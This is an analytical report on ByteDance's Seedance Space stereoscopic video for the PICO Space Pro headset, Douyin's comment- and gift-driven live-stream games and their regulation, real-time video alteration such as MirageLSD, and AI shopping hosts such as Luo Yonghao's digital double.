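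### Video that surrounds the viewer

Seedance Space makes 180-degree stereoscopic video. The picture fills the half-sphere in front of the viewer, who can look up or to either side. The video has a separate image for each eye, and the two differ slightly because people's eyes are about 6.3 centimetres apart. The brain interprets the differences as depth.

These differences shrink quickly with distance. Measured against something very far away, an object shifts between the two images by an angle of roughly

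**shift (in radians) = distance between the eyes ÷ distance to the object.**

For a lamp post two metres away, this comes to 1.8 degrees. Pico's new headset displays about 40 pixels per degree, so the lamp post shifts by 72 pixels, while a building 20 metres away shifts by 7. The model has to get these shifts right across the whole scene and keep them steady from frame to frame, or the building will seem to swell and wobble.

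Detail is also a problem because the picture covers such a wide angle. 雷峰网's *PICO Space Pro 正式发布，分体式架构赋能全新空间智能体验* (2026) puts the sharpness at the centre at the equivalent of about 16K. If that means roughly 15,400 pixels around a full circle, that is 43 pixels per degree, close to the 45 that the headset can show in the middle of its display. According to Lignel's *ByteDance Seedance Space generates 180-degree 3D video for PICO's new headset* (2026), the format concentrates detail towards the front, where people mostly look.

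爱范儿's *豆包版 Vision Pro发布，能超越苹果吗？* (2026) points out that the two images create an illusion of depth by suggesting different distances, but all the light comes from one fixed focal plane. If a generated spoon floats close to the viewer's face, their eyes turn inwards to look at it while focusing further away, which can be tiring.

*字节跳动发布Seedance Space，AI生成视频从二维走向三维* (凤凰网科技, 2026) reports that ByteDance advertised Seedance Space with a slogan about generating a scene and stepping straight into it. The slogan overstates what a wearer can do. The video contains only the view from one point, so when a wearer steps forward, the whole scene moves with them. They can't get closer to anything in it or pick anything up.

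Pico did present a performance at the launch that people can walk around in. It uses 4D Gaussian splatting to rebuild a real performance, which must be filmed first, as three-dimensional data that changes over time. A viewer could then stand beside a singer at a concert.

### An app for owners and a tool for studios

Owners of the headset use Seedance Space through an app called PICO Story. They choose a template and describe the people, setting and plot aloud, and the app generates the video, according to 凤凰网科技's *字节跳动旗下头显PICO Space Pro发布* (2026). The app can also work from footage of real places. 字母榜 reported that Pico showed an old photograph turned into an immersive video. This may be the most persuasive use, because many people would like to stand in their grandparents' kitchen, and a phone screen can't offer quite the same experience.

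The app can also convert classic films into immersive versions and put the user into a scene beside the stars. Lignel noted that Pico had not explained how it licenses this. Rights holders may well object, so the feature could be more limited than it sounds.

PICO Story Studio is the professional version and runs on a computer. Creators use it to manage their material, generate several clips, edit them together and preview the result in a headset. TechNode's *ByteDance's PICO launches Space Pro headset with separate computing unit* (2026) adds that production teams get a shared workspace.

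The tools for joining clips are probably essential. Seedance Space builds on Seedance 2.5, and if it has the same 30-second limit, a 20-minute film needs at least 40 clips, with faces, rooms and light that stay consistent across them.

According to Lignel, ByteDance has not published a maximum clip length or frame rate for Seedance Space, or said whether the model runs on the headset, on its computing unit or on ByteDance's servers. It has not announced prices for generating video or a way for outside developers to connect their own software. A studio therefore can't yet work out what a minute of video would cost.

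### Fifty hours, and another every day

Pico promised more than 3,000 minutes (50 hours) of immersive video at launch, and at least another hour every day. The catalogue includes nature documentaries, science fiction, history, music and short dramas. Someone who watched two hours a day would catch up after about 50 days, and then have about one new hour a day. That is a respectable amount for a headset, although each viewer will like only some of it.

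雷峰网 names three of the 180-degree titles made with outside creative teams: 《万妖图录传》, 《谁让这个文盲修仙的》 and 《风水天师》. Fantasy stories with monsters and immortals are a sensible choice, because they are expensive to film and viewers easily forgive small errors in a monster.

The best-known title, a film based on *The Three-Body Problem* called 《三体·二向箔危机》, is a poor guide to what Seedance Space can do. 雷峰网 lists it as 360-degree video, separately from the generated content, along with an enhanced version of the BBC's *Planet Earth III*. Pico is co-producing the film with the rights company Three-Body Universe, and Lu Beike is directing it. Pico also plans an interactive virtual-reality experience based on the series *Black Mirror*, in connection with a new game licensed by Banijay Rights.

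At the launch, presenters said that a 20-minute immersive film made with Seedance Space cost one fifteenth as much as one made by conventional shooting and computer graphics, and took a fifth of the time, but they gave no breakdown.

Suppose a conventional film costs 3 million yuan and takes 20 weeks. At those two fractions, making it with Seedance Space would cost 200,000 yuan and take four weeks. Spending per week would fall by two-thirds, from 150,000 yuan to 50,000. Four weeks is still a long time for 20 minutes of video, which suggests people do a lot of the work, perhaps writing, choosing between versions and fixing shots that don't match.

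The saving also depends on the kind of production used for comparison. A large reduction is believable for immersive films that combine live action with computer graphics, because they are among the most expensive kinds of video to make. An ordinary short drama, filmed quickly in a few rented rooms, would not necessarily become 15 times cheaper. The presenters did not say whether the figure includes the full price of computing or only what ByteDance charges itself.

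Even on these terms, an hour a day is demanding. It amounts to three 20-minute films, and if each takes four weeks, 84 have to be in production at once. Pico can fill some of the hour with shorter and simpler videos, but it will need many outside creators to keep up the pace for years.

### The report, the demonstration and the product

ByteDance has not linked Seedance Space to the model in Bloomberg's story. The table compares what Bloomberg's sources described with what ByteDance showed in October and sold in December.

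| | Reported model (September) | Demonstration (October) | Seedance Space (December) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Starting point** | Seedance | Not disclosed | Seedance 2.5 |
| **Real time** | Yes, at 20 frames per second with 0.05 seconds of latency, according to one person | Appeared so, but ByteDance gave no figures | No sign of it; the user receives a finished video |
| **Interactive** | Yes, by voice and movement in a headset | Yes, by keyboard and mouse; Tim could add objects and doors | No, except that the viewer can look around |
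| **Spatial** | Yes, with worlds to enter | Yes, with a room to fly through, shown on a flat screen | Partly; it has depth and a wide view, but from one fixed point |
| **In the cloud** | Yes | Not disclosed | Not disclosed |
| **Available to the public** | No | No | Yes, in China, with the Space Pro |

The October demonstration is much closer to the reported model than Seedance Space is, except in availability. Seedance Space adds a wide picture with matching images for two eyes, which the demonstration lacked. A real-time model for headsets would need the capabilities of both, and ByteDance has not yet shown them together.

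Putting them together will take a lot of computing power. ByteDance's 2025 research model needed eight chips to generate a 1280 × 720 picture, and the Space Pro's two displays have about 30 times as many pixels, 27 million in total. Because the headset tracks the wearer's eyes, ByteDance could avoid much of that work by generating fine detail only where they are looking. That would still take much more computing than generating a picture for a phone.

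Pico had planned to launch the Space Pro headset on 2 September. On 24 August it postponed the launch to the fourth quarter, saying that it had seen "an exciting new opportunity" in final testing and wanted to make a major software upgrade, as 李 reported. Soon afterwards, Bloomberg's sources described a real-time model that could arrive as early as October. The headset came out without that model, which makes it less likely that Pico had delayed the launch to wait for it. According to 字母榜, the extra three months made it possible to add Seedance Space and a built-in version of the Doubao chatbot.

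### The headset as a route to an audience

The Space Pro is a good headset by most accounts. The part on the wearer's head weighs 264 grams, because Pico moved the battery and main chips into a separate pocket-sized box. Meta's Quest 3 weighs 515 grams, although that includes its battery and processor, and Apple's Vision Pro weighs 750 to 800 grams. Pico says people can wear the Space Pro comfortably for more than two hours, long enough for a film or an evening of short dramas.

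The headset's 90 Hz refresh rate is also less of a problem for Seedance Space than it would be for a world generated live. The half-sphere of video already exists when the viewer presses play, so the headset only has to show the part they are facing, without waiting for a data centre.

The price is a much bigger obstacle. Pico's headset lists for 15,999 yuan. Most headlines gave the launch price of 13,499 yuan, about $2,000, but Pico limited that offer to 1,000 headsets a day for five days, according to 雷峰网, so at most 5,000 people could get it. Buyers outside China have to wait until 2027.

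Two million people have used Pico's headsets over the past ten years, and many have presumably stopped. Even all two million would be a tiny audience for ByteDance. Its drama app Hongguo had 356 million monthly users in May, according to figures from the research firm QuestMobile cited by 新眸, so a drama there could reach two million people by drawing less than 1% of the app's users.

The whole headset market is shrinking too. 字母榜 cited estimates from the research firm IDC that companies shipped 548,000 virtual- and mixed-reality headsets worldwide in the second quarter of 2026, down 23.3% from about 714,000 a year earlier. Even if all of them had been Picos, the company would have needed almost a year at that rate to add another two million users. Apple has reportedly paused a major redesign of the Vision Pro, Meta has made virtual reality a lower priority, and other companies are turning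 to light AI glasses that cost a fraction as much.

### Whether more content will bring more users

Li Xiaokai, Pico's head, who has named content as the industry's main problem, told 智东西 that AI could now help to solve it because large models had made production far more efficient. There is too little to watch on headsets, so few people buy them, which leaves studios with too small an audience to justify making immersive films. If a film costs a fifteenth as much, a studio can afford to make one for a much smaller audience, and having more to watch may lead more people to buy headsets.

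字母榜 named weight and a shortage of native content as the two main weaknesses of Apple's first Vision Pro. Seedance Space gave Pico 50 hours of video at launch, which conventional production could hardly have supplied at a reasonable price. Owners who run out of things to watch can also make their own.

ByteDance has tried to fill the gap before, however. 字母榜 recalled that it spent heavily on rights and subsidies after buying Pico, but the supply of content never grew much. Making production cheap may not be enough either. People may also not want a headset because it shuts them off from others in the room, and because a phone already gives them more video than they could ever watch. 字母榜's conclusion that Pico still couldn't persuade ordinary people they needed an expensive headset seems fair.

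Low costs don't guarantee creators an income either. The film in the invented example above costs 200,000 yuan. With a million viewers, that is 0.2 yuan each, which advertising might cover. If only 5,000 people watch, each has to bring in 40 yuan before the creator earns anything, and more if Pico takes a share. That is far less than the 600 yuan each that conventional production would need, but it is still a lot for a 20-minute film.

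How Pico will share revenue is still unanswered, and this is the largest gap in Li's argument. A fixed fee for each film would protect creators from the small audience, but ByteDance would bear the cost. A share of viewing revenue would leave the risk with creators, and most would probably earn more making ordinary short dramas for phones. Li gave no sales target and told reporters that the team also cared about whether buyers kept using the headset. That is the right thing to measure for a device that people tend to stop using, but it doesn't give creators an income in the meantime.

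### Lighter, but not cheaper

On 29 October, 字母榜 still described lightness and low cost as advantages that the cloud gave Pico. Five weeks later, the Space Pro was very light, but it was also Pico's most expensive consumer headset to date.

Pico made the headset light by moving the computing from the wearer's head to a box in their pocket, which differs from the approach the reports had suggested. A thin optical cable carries the pictures and sensor data between the headset and the box. The box contains a top-end Snapdragon processor, 16 gigabytes of memory and Luna, a chip that Pico designed to process the signals from 13 sensors. This hardware doesn't look like that of a cheap terminal for streaming from a data centre.

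Pico could leave out much of the main processor and memory in a headset that only played streamed worlds, because the cloud would generate them. The wearer would still need two very sharp displays, lenses, and cameras that track their head and eyes. The sensor processing that re-projection relies on would also have to stay close to the wearer.

字母榜 judged that the launch price left Pico with a very thin margin, and 智东西 reported that Pico described the headset as a product made regardless of cost, so profit doesn't seem to explain the price. Li told reporters that he wanted a general-purpose device for office work, films, games and creative work, and that such a device could not have a weak point. A simpler headset could be cheaper, but Pico hasn't announced one. ByteDance is also doing early research on AI glasses, although Li said that glasses couldn't yet deliver immersive stories.

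## Live streams as games: Douyin rooms steered by comments and gifts

Douyin's live rooms already have a far larger audience than headsets would give ByteDance for generated worlds. In some rooms, viewers play a game together by typing comments and sending gifts. These games are called 弹幕游戏 in Chinese, after the comments (弹幕, or *danmu*) that scroll across a video. In a typical game, a red side fights a blue side. Viewers type a word to join a side and send gifts to summon soldiers, while the host plays or comments on the fight.

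The genre took off on the video site Bilibili in February 2022, according to *Let's Play Together through Channels* (Wang and Lu, 2023), which draws on observations of 50 such channels and interviews with 13 players. Douyin's version started about a year later. Youxichaguan's *Are opportunities for mini-game developers limited to mini-games?*, an account of a 2026 Douyin developer event, lists racing, dance games and tournaments alongside the red-and-blue battles. One game, *Above the Blue Clouds*, has run since the genre began on Douyin and still earns a stable income, so the appeal isn't only novelty.

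The same article recommends live rooms for experimenting with content that AI generates in real time. It reads like publicity for Douyin, but it shows that the idea of combining the two already existed.

### How a comment moves a character

In *Garden Fight*, one of the Bilibili games that Wang and Lu observed, each player gets a character on a shared map. A player types a comment telling the character to go to crossroads 7, and it walks there. A game like this needs four steps:

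1. **The platform passes on the comment.** topppy (2023), a developer who explained on a personal blog how to build such a game for Bilibili, starts by applying for a key that lets a program receive a room's comments. For Douyin, 云桧 and 卓, in *抖音弹幕游戏开发之第5集*, a tutorial on ByteDance's developer site, open a permanent connection and run a short function whenever a message arrives.
2. **The program interprets it.** It finds the character that belongs to the sender and checks that crossroads 7 exists. A remark such as "good evening" matches no command, so the program ignores it.
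3. **The game engine changes its data.** It sets the character's destination, works out a path and moves the character a little in every frame. A gift works in much the same way. The program looks up what that gift does, perhaps adding five soldiers to the sender's side, and adds them.
4. **The picture goes back to the room.** Streaming software called OBS captures the game's window and broadcasts it, as it would a camera.

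Likes can also steer a game. The documentation of 抖音开放平台, Douyin's platform for outside developers, describes a function that gives a plug-in the total number of likes in a room, but not the names of the viewers who sent them. A game could start a rainstorm at 10,000 likes, but it couldn't use this function to reward those viewers. The developer needs permission to use the function, and Douyin rejects requests that come too often.

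On Bilibili, the game usually runs on the channel owner's computer. ZEGO, a company that sells live-streaming software, documents a different setup, where a host starts the game from an Android phone and a cloud game engine runs it. ByteDance's reported model would need a similar setup because it generates its video in data centres.

A world model would mainly change the third step. The program would turn the comment into an instruction for the model, and the model would generate a picture of the result. ByteDance could leave most of the rest as it is, so live rooms are one of the easier places to try the model.

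### Who gets the money

Douyin added live streaming in 2018, according to Ye's *Streamer-Interface-Viewer Entanglement in Popular Chinese Social Media Apps*, and hosts have earned money from gifts since then. In a comment-driven game, the platform, the host and the developer all need a share of the gift money.

The terms for Douyin's early in-app games give a rough idea of the platform's share of income. Song reported in *ByteDance's Douyin launches first game to take on Tencent* that Douyin charged outside developers a 5% channel fee and took 30% to 50% of their income from advertising and tips. If both charges applied to the same 100 yuan, the developer kept between 45 and 65 yuan. Those terms date from when Douyin had 500 million monthly users and included no share for a host, so the split for today's live games is probably quite different.

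Suppose, using invented shares, that the platform keeps 50 yuan of a 100-yuan gift, the host gets 35 and the developer gets 15. A game that runs on the host's own computer costs the developer almost nothing per hour. If the developer had to pay about 36 yuan an hour for a generated stream, viewers would have to send about 240 yuan in gifts every hour to cover that cost. That is only 0.24 yuan each in a room of 1,000 people, but 12 yuan each in a room of 20. Small rooms might have to stay with ordinary games unless ByteDance paid for the computing.

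### How big the business is

ChoZan, a consultancy, credits Douyin with 830 million live-stream users in late 2024, or 75% of China's internet users, but that figure probably covers every Chinese platform. ChoZan also puts the goods sold through Douyin in 2024 at more than 3 trillion yuan, with 58% of sales coming from live streams. That works out at more than 1.7 trillion yuan of live-stream shopping, but most of this money goes to sellers, and the figure doesn't measure spending on gifts.

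Youxichaguan reported that comment-driven games had steady growth in revenue, viewers and high-earning hosts over three years, but it gave no totals. It gave percentages for all of Douyin's gaming features, which include other kinds of game. In 2025, daily users of these features rose by 42%, the money spent through them by 69%, and the number of developers earning anything by 106%. Spending per daily user therefore rose by about 19%, while the average income per earning developer fell by about 18%.

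More than 80% of the traffic to Douyin's live games is organic, coming through hosts and sharing rather than paid advertising. This suits small teams, which can't afford to buy an audience. It also means a generated world would have to appeal to hosts first, since they choose what to stream.

DoNews reported that live-streaming revenue at Douyu, a platform known for game streams, fell 18.5% in the first quarter of 2026, and that NetEase was closing its streaming service, CC, at the end of August. Some of their viewers may have moved to Douyin. But people can also lose interest in sending gifts, which gives platforms a reason to look for new formats.

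### A thousand people in one town

ByteDance has shown only one person steering its world, so any account of how 1,000 viewers would share it is inferred from existing comment games and published research models.

Suppose the 1,000 viewers are watching a generated town on one shared stream, and 200 of them type a request within 15 seconds. Ninety ask for rain, 60 ask for snow, and the other 50 each ask for something different, such as a dragon.

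An ordinary game accepts a short list of commands, so it can count them easily. In a room steered by comments, a language model would first have to recognise that "make it pour" and "rain please" mean the same thing, and remove anything abusive or illegal. There then needs to be a way to choose among the remaining requests.

- **A vote.** Rain wins with 45%, and 110 people don't get what they asked for. If tastes stay the same, it will rain all evening.
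- **A draw.** The program picks one comment at random, which gives rain a 45% chance, snow 30% and the dragon 0.5%. Unusual ideas sometimes win, but the town may stop making sense.
- **Payment.** The biggest gift decides. This earns the most in the short run, but most viewers end up watching what a few people have bought.
- **The host's choice.** The host picks a request and builds a story around it. This is slower and depends on the host's judgement, but that judgement is often why people came.

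A mixture would probably work best, with the host choosing among the three most popular requests. Viewers would have some influence, and the host would be responsible for keeping the evening interesting.

Taking turns wouldn't work, because if the town changed once a minute, it would take almost 17 hours for all 1,000 viewers to get a turn.

In 2014, viewers of "Twitch Plays Pokémon" jointly controlled a single character in *Pokémon Red* by typing commands. It set a Guinness record for the most participants in a single-player online game, but the format didn't grow much afterwards. By 2022, Twitch had fewer than 30 active channels of this kind, and the category had about 400,000 followers. *Puppy Disco*, a single Bilibili channel where each viewer makes their own character dance, had more than 800,000 subscribers.

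Wang and Lu attribute the difference to control. When too many people send commands to one character, nobody can feel their own influence, and participation breaks down. Giving each person their own character solves this. The explanation is convincing, though the comparison doesn't prove it because the two sites have different audiences. Li, Ma and colleagues (2024) are more hopeful about crowdsourced control in *Examining the Use of DanMu for Crowdsourcing Control in Virtual Gatherings*, where they present it as part of a new wave of interaction in 3D spaces.

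A world model would struggle to give every viewer a character. A 1280 × 720 picture has 921,600 pixels, so 1,000 characters would each get a square about 30 pixels wide, with no room for the background. An ordinary game can keep track of all the characters in its data, but a model that generates only images would have to keep track of 1,000 tiny figures and apply a separate command to each. ByteDance's 2025 research model followed one person's pose or one camera.

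A fully generated live room would therefore probably return to the shared control that did less well on Twitch, which is a serious weakness. The host can partly make up for this by naming viewers and answering them, which "Twitch Plays Pokémon" couldn't do, but a viewer who asks for a dragon and never gets one may still prefer a game that gives them a small soldier to command.

### Fourteen seconds to make it rain

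A live broadcast reaches viewers late because the platform has to compress and distribute it, and apps store a few seconds of video to prevent stuttering. The table is based on a broadcast delay of five seconds and a viewer who asks for rain after seeing something happen in the town.

| Step | Time taken | Total so far |
|---|---|---|
| The picture reaches the viewer | 5 seconds | 5 seconds |
| The viewer reacts and types | 4 seconds | 9 seconds |
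| The comment reaches the model | 0.1 seconds | 9.1 seconds |
| The model generates the first wet frame | 0.05 seconds | 9.15 seconds |
| The new picture reaches the viewer | 5 seconds | 14.15 seconds |

The model's reported latency hardly matters here because it accounts for less than half a percent of the wait. A model ten times slower would add less than half a second, and ByteDance could use the extra time to improve the picture.

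The delay rules out anything that needs quick reactions. Viewers can't warn someone who is about to be hit by a cart, because the collision has already happened by the time they see the cart coming. They can still choose the weather or who comes through the gate next.

Different viewers also have different delays. Suppose a vote stays open for 15 seconds and the picture takes between three and eight seconds to arrive. Viewers with the shortest delay have 12 seconds to answer, and those with the longest have seven. That is good enough for a vote, but a rule that rewards the first comment would favour the same people every time.

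With a direct connection to the data centre, the host could see changes in perhaps a tenth of a second, without waiting for the broadcast, and play properly. Some games on Twitch already let viewers set challenges for the person playing, and the same idea would suit a generated world well. For example, viewers could fill a street with ice that the host has to cross.

### What a gift would buy

The biggest gain would be variety. A developer put Crossroads 7 in *Garden Fight*, and regular players will soon know the whole map. In a generated town, viewers could ask for a river, then a bridge, then a market on the bridge, and nobody would have to draw them beforehand.

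字母榜 described demonstrations of Google's Genie 4 in which a user made it rain or had a person appear on a street corner, and characters joined in conversations. Testers said they could set up an event and the model would generate what followed. In a live stream, a host could announce that the mayor has disappeared and let viewers find out why. The demonstrations had one user in charge, so they don't show that a crowd would produce anything as coherent.

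The biggest loss would be reliability. Suppose a 10-yuan gift buys five soldiers. In an ordinary game, the program adds exactly five, each with the same strength, and removes them when they lose. A world model might draw only four, merge two as they pass behind a wall, or lose all five when the camera turns away. Such errors matter little for scenery like clouds, but a viewer who paid for a missing soldier will want a refund.

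Scoring would also be less reliable. In a coded battle, the program counts the survivors to decide the winner, and two identical armies have an equal chance. In a generated battle, the model produces video that looks like fighting, and a red army might win because red armies won more often in the training videos. Current models are also weak on physics. 李 reported that the best result on Apple-π, the physics test from Nanyang Technological University, was only 0.473. Few people would trust such a model to decide the winner when money is involved.

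The sensible design keeps the soldiers and the score in ordinary code and has the model generate the surroundings. Soldiers would be able to walk through a generated river unless the code treated it as an obstacle, so developers would have to decide which generated features affect play.

### Children and expensive surprises

When a gift could produce anything from drizzle to a dragon, instead of always summoning five soldiers, buying it is more like buying a lottery ticket than making an ordinary purchase. A viewer who doesn't get the dragon can immediately pay for another try, while the host cheers and hundreds of people watch. Such gifts could lead people to spend more than they can afford, and children might find it hardest to stop.

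Some children already spend too much on ordinary gifts. 亓 (2026), in a newspaper commentary, describes an eight-year-old girl who gave hosts more than 70,000 yuan (about $10,000), a ten-year-old boy who spent money meant for a family member's medical treatment, and a 16-year-old who gave more than 60,000 yuan because of a fake romance. Comment games also attract young players. Two of the 13 people Wang and Lu interviewed were 15.

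These cases are good evidence that gifts can do serious harm, but they don't show that unpredictable results make the harm worse. The fake romance relied on affection rather than chance. Some viewers might even be put off if they keep paying for spectacular effects and getting dull ones. Even so, the risk is serious enough that ByteDance shouldn't test it on children.

China has tightened its rules on live-stream gifts in stages. In 2020, the broadcasting regulator required people who send gifts to use their real names and told platforms to cap gifts, China Daily reported at the time. The latest rules, in a notice from the Office of the Central Cyberspace Affairs Commission, took effect on 4 April 2026, according to the law firm Han Kun's list of new regulations. An official told Xinhua that some hosts used sexual suggestion or false identities to get gifts, and some platforms had poorly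 regulated gift features.

*China's cyberspace regulator imposes new rules on livestream tipping services* (Jiang, 2026) summarises the notice's age limits. Platforms may not offer gifting to children under eight. Children from eight to 16 need a guardian's consent. From 16, the platform must either get a guardian's consent or check proof of income. 亓 points out that the limits follow China's Civil Code, which treats 16-year-olds who live mainly on their own earnings as adults for these purposes.

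Age limits don't help much when a child uses a parent's phone. The notice requires platforms to check accounts when they suspect this and to act if a child sent the gifts, and 亓 adds that they must settle refund disputes in the way that best protects the child. But a child can spend a lot in one evening before the platform suspects anything. The spending caps and reminders that the notice also requires may help more, because they apply no matter who is using the phone.

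Other parts of the notice would affect the design of a generated world directly:

- Platforms that offer gifts or interactive features must set clear rules and explain them briefly. "This gift may change the world" would hardly meet that standard.
- Platforms may not show what someone has spent without their consent. A banner announcing who paid 10 yuan for the rain would need the viewer's permission.
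- Platforms may not encourage gifts with cash back. A game that returned money when the dragon failed to appear would have to make sure that this was a real refund and not a reason to keep playing.

A room could comply by selling the request instead of the result. A gift could buy ten extra votes or a guaranteed place on the host's list. Ordinary code can count votes and places exactly, so buyers would know what they were getting, even if nobody could predict how the dragon would look. People could still outbid each other, so the room would still need a cap.

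Jiang's summary doesn't mention paid outcomes that depend on chance, though the notice also lists banned ways to make money from gifts. Douyin itself had penalised 55,000 live rooms in 2026 by mid-April for steering viewers towards gambling, DoNews reported. If viewers could win something they could sell, a generated game would start to look like gambling too. A version on TikTok, which operates outside China, would have to follow other countries' rules.

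An older Chinese rule might cause more trouble. The Taiwanese site KOC quotes regulations, apparently from 2022, that forbid platforms from streaming online games the authorities haven't approved. They also ban minors from sending gifts in game streams, which is stricter than the 2026 notice. If a generated town counts as a game, officials would have to approve something that viewers invent during the stream. ByteDance could argue that it is a live show rather than a game, but that would be harder to defend once the room had teams, scores and soldiers that viewers paid for.

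## AI presenters and altered video in live streams

AI already generates part of some live broadcasts. Some models redraw the camera's picture during the stream, and others generate a presenter who sells goods in place of a person. These models have less to generate than one showing a town steered by viewers' comments, which would have to generate everything on screen.

### Turning a bedroom into a castle

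In July 2025 the start-up Decart released MirageLSD, which changes live video to match a written prompt. If a streamer types "medieval castle" and then lifts a mug, viewers might see a knight lifting a goblet. The model generates each frame from its own last three frames, the newest camera frame and the prompt. Without the earlier frames, the goblet might flicker between silver and gold.

Decart reported 24 frames per second and a response time under 40 milliseconds. The Decoder's *Decart launches MirageLSD, an AI model that transforms live video feeds* gave 20 frames per second at 768 × 432 pixels. PetaPixel's *Mirage is the World's First AI Video That Can Transform Live Footage* (2025) gave the same figures, and put the delay at about 100 milliseconds per frame. Each frame has to wait for the one before, so a model that spent 100 milliseconds on each would produce only 10 per second. The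 delay therefore probably includes other steps, such as sending the video to a data centre and back.

Either delay is acceptable for a live stream, because viewers already see everything several seconds late. The streamer only has to delay the sound by the same amount to match the lips. Resolution is a bigger limitation, because the video has little more than a third as many pixels as a 1280 × 720 picture.

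To limit drift, Decart trained the model on deliberately damaged past frames, and Helios later used a similar method. Decart describes the result as infinite video, but its report gives no measurements from long sessions.

The model uses only a few previous frames, so characters and rooms can change during a long stream. Users have little control over particular objects. Extreme changes of style can also distort shapes, so a chair might lose an arm when the scene becomes a castle.

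Decart later advertised a second version, which it said kept every detail of the original scene. It now promotes Lucy 2.5 as its model for live video in *The Live AI Lab the World Runs On*, and that model may well have fewer of these faults.

People already use Decart's technology in live streams on Twitch, TikTok and YouTube, according to 许's August 2026 article on Anthropic's talks to buy the company, *IPO前大动作！Anthropic拟60亿美元收购芯片优化公司Decart AI*. (Anthropic has since ended the talks, according to Kanchwala's *Anthropic Walks Away From ₹52,800 Crore Deal To Acquire Decart AI*.) In a Decart advertisement shown in Pearl's *Anthropic Is Reportedly Looking to Buy This Seemingly Un-Anthropic-Like Startup* (2026), an anime-style woman appears to host a Twitch stream. 许 names no streamers and gives no numbers, so people may use the technology regularly, or most may try it only once.

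### Why redrawing is easier than inventing

When the streamer stands up, the camera shows where the head, arms and chair are, so MirageLSD only has to generate their appearance. A world model would have to generate the whole movement, including where the chair goes when pushed back.

The model also has to retain less of the scene. If the streamer points the camera at the window for ten seconds and then back at the desk, the next camera frame shows where the desk is. Invented details don't appear in the camera feed, so the model has to retain those itself. The three past frames in Decart's notation cover an eighth of a second, so a tapestry that replaced a poster on the wall may have a different pattern when the camera returns to it.

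What the camera films also limits what can happen in altered video. One of Decart's demonstrations turned a fight with sticks into a fight with lightsabers, which works well because people are actually swinging something of the right shape. If a viewer asks for a dragon, the streamer may have to transform something already in the shot, such as a cat. A streamer whose bedroom appears as a castle can't walk out into a forest, because the bedroom walls are still there.

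The start-up 形界智能 has tried something in between with its real-time models. In a demonstration described by 极客公园, someone mimes driving in front of a laptop's camera and a car on screen follows. The model takes the steering from the camera video but has to generate the road itself. The delay for Rise, the company's newer model, is half a second, at least five times the figures for MirageLSD. This comparison is rough because the companies may measure delay differently, but it fits the idea that generating the road is the hard part.

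ByteDance's 2025 research model could animate a person from a stream of body poses, and Douyin's hosts are already on camera. ByteDance could therefore probably offer altered camera video well before it offers whole worlds.

### Luo Yonghao's double

On 15 June 2025, a digital avatar of Luo Yonghao hosted a shopping stream on Baidu, the Chinese search company. Luo is a former phone entrepreneur and one of China's best-known live-stream sellers. A second avatar played the co-host, and the two bantered and gestured together. TechNode's *Luo Yonghao’s digital avatar draws over 13 million viewers* (2025) reported that the stream lasted more than six hours and sold more than 55 million yuan ($7.66 million) of goods.

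The newsletter AI News reported that Baidu's system used 13,000 data sources to produce 97,000 characters of product descriptions and more than 8,300 gestures. Over the six-hour broadcast, that is a gesture every 2.6 seconds and about 270 characters a minute, a normal pace for spoken Chinese, so the text was long enough to fill almost the whole broadcast. AI News called the material scripted but also said that the system generated it in real time, so it is unclear how much of it people had approved beforehand. The figures also leave out the staff who presumably chose the products, agreed prices with brands and watched for mistakes.

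Luo had hosted a stream in person on the same platform three weeks earlier. GMT8 Press (2025) reported its length and sales, and a newsletter from the Hong Kong university HKUST (2025) reported its audience.

| | Luo in person, 23 May | Digital double, 15 June |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 4 hours | More than 6 hours |
| Audience | 10.75 million | More than 13 million |
| Sales | More than 50 million yuan | More than 55 million yuan |
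| Sales per hour | About 12.5 million yuan | About 9 million yuan |

The double sold about 10% more in total but roughly a quarter less per hour. The June stream had the advantage of novelty and came just before the 618 shopping festival, when many people look for bargains. But later hours may sell less whoever is presenting, and two broadcasts are too few to separate these effects from the effect of using a double.

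Many viewers presumably came for Luo, so the double's success doesn't show that viewers are indifferent to real people. A double of an unknown person would hardly have drawn 13 million views.

### When a real host is worth the money

A common objection to AI presenters is that viewers buy from someone they trust, who has held the product and can be embarrassed if it breaks. The lower hourly sales of Luo's double give this some support. Performers are also doing well. 环球网's *2026抖音直播行业生态大会召开* (2026), a report from a Douyin industry conference, counted 128 million performance streams on the app in 2025, up 26% in a year. That figure measures broadcasts rather than viewers, but people wouldn't keep performing without an audience.

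The best evidence on the other side comes from Baidu. CIW News' *China's livestream boom just went fully digital* reported that the company's AI hosts cut operating costs by more than 80% and raised average sales by 62%, and that China has more than 100,000 AI hosts. Baidu sells this technology, and the sales figure may partly reflect longer hours. A shop that went from streaming four hours a day to 24 could raise its total sales by 62% even if its sales per hour fell by 73%.

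For many shops, an AI host may be more profitable than a human even if it sells less. Suppose a human host costs 300 yuan an hour, an AI host costs 60, and the shop keeps 20% of its sales before paying the host. If the AI host sells a quarter less, as Luo's double did, it is still more profitable when the human would sell less than 4,800 yuan an hour.

| Hourly sales with a person | Shop's profit with a person | Shop's profit with an AI host |
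|---|---|---|
| 3,000 yuan | 300 yuan | 390 yuan |
| 4,800 yuan | 660 yuan | 660 yuan |
| 30,000 yuan | 5,700 yuan | 4,440 yuan |

With these invented costs, the AI host is the better choice only below 4,800 yuan an hour. Small shops can have good reason to replace human hosts even if viewers prefer them, especially at three in the morning. If that is right, famous hosts have much less to fear than people paid by the hour to read out product details.

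A platform has to consider the combined effect of all its live streams. If thousands of shops leave an AI host talking all night, each may gain a little while the app as a whole becomes duller. Tencent's WeChat seems to have worried about this. Le reported in *Tencent’s WeChat breaks ranks to ban digital influencers in live streaming* that WeChat's draft rules treated AI hosts as low-quality content, while China's other big platforms still allowed them.

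### What Douyin and TikTok allow

In May 2023 Douyin told creators to label AI-generated content clearly and to register digital avatars under their real names. It also required people, rather than AI alone, to control an avatar's live interactions, according to Dao Insights' *Douyin tasks creators with labelling AI-driven content*. It is unclear whether that last rule still applies. If it does, Douyin would not allow a broadcast like the one on Baidu, where the avatars answered viewers by themselves. It is also unclear how many of China's AI hosts appear on Douyin. At the April 2026 conference, Douyin named virtual streaming as one of its developing formats, but that may include cartoon figures that people control with their movements.

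Douyin has been stricter about impersonation. In July 2026 its shopping business introduced a tool that lets sellers register their names and faces to protect against AI copies, according to IT之家's *抖音电商上线“肖像保护功能”* (2026). On 4 December Douyin revised its AI rules for local services such as restaurants and hotels. DoNews' *抖音生活服务发布AIGC创作新规* lists bans on inventing shops or products and on using a virtual person to review a place that nobody visited. The rules also ban using AI to fake a queue outside a restaurant, according to 财闻's *抖音生活服务新规* (2026). They don't cover live streams that sell goods, but they suggest how Douyin would view a generated setting that made a product look better than it is.

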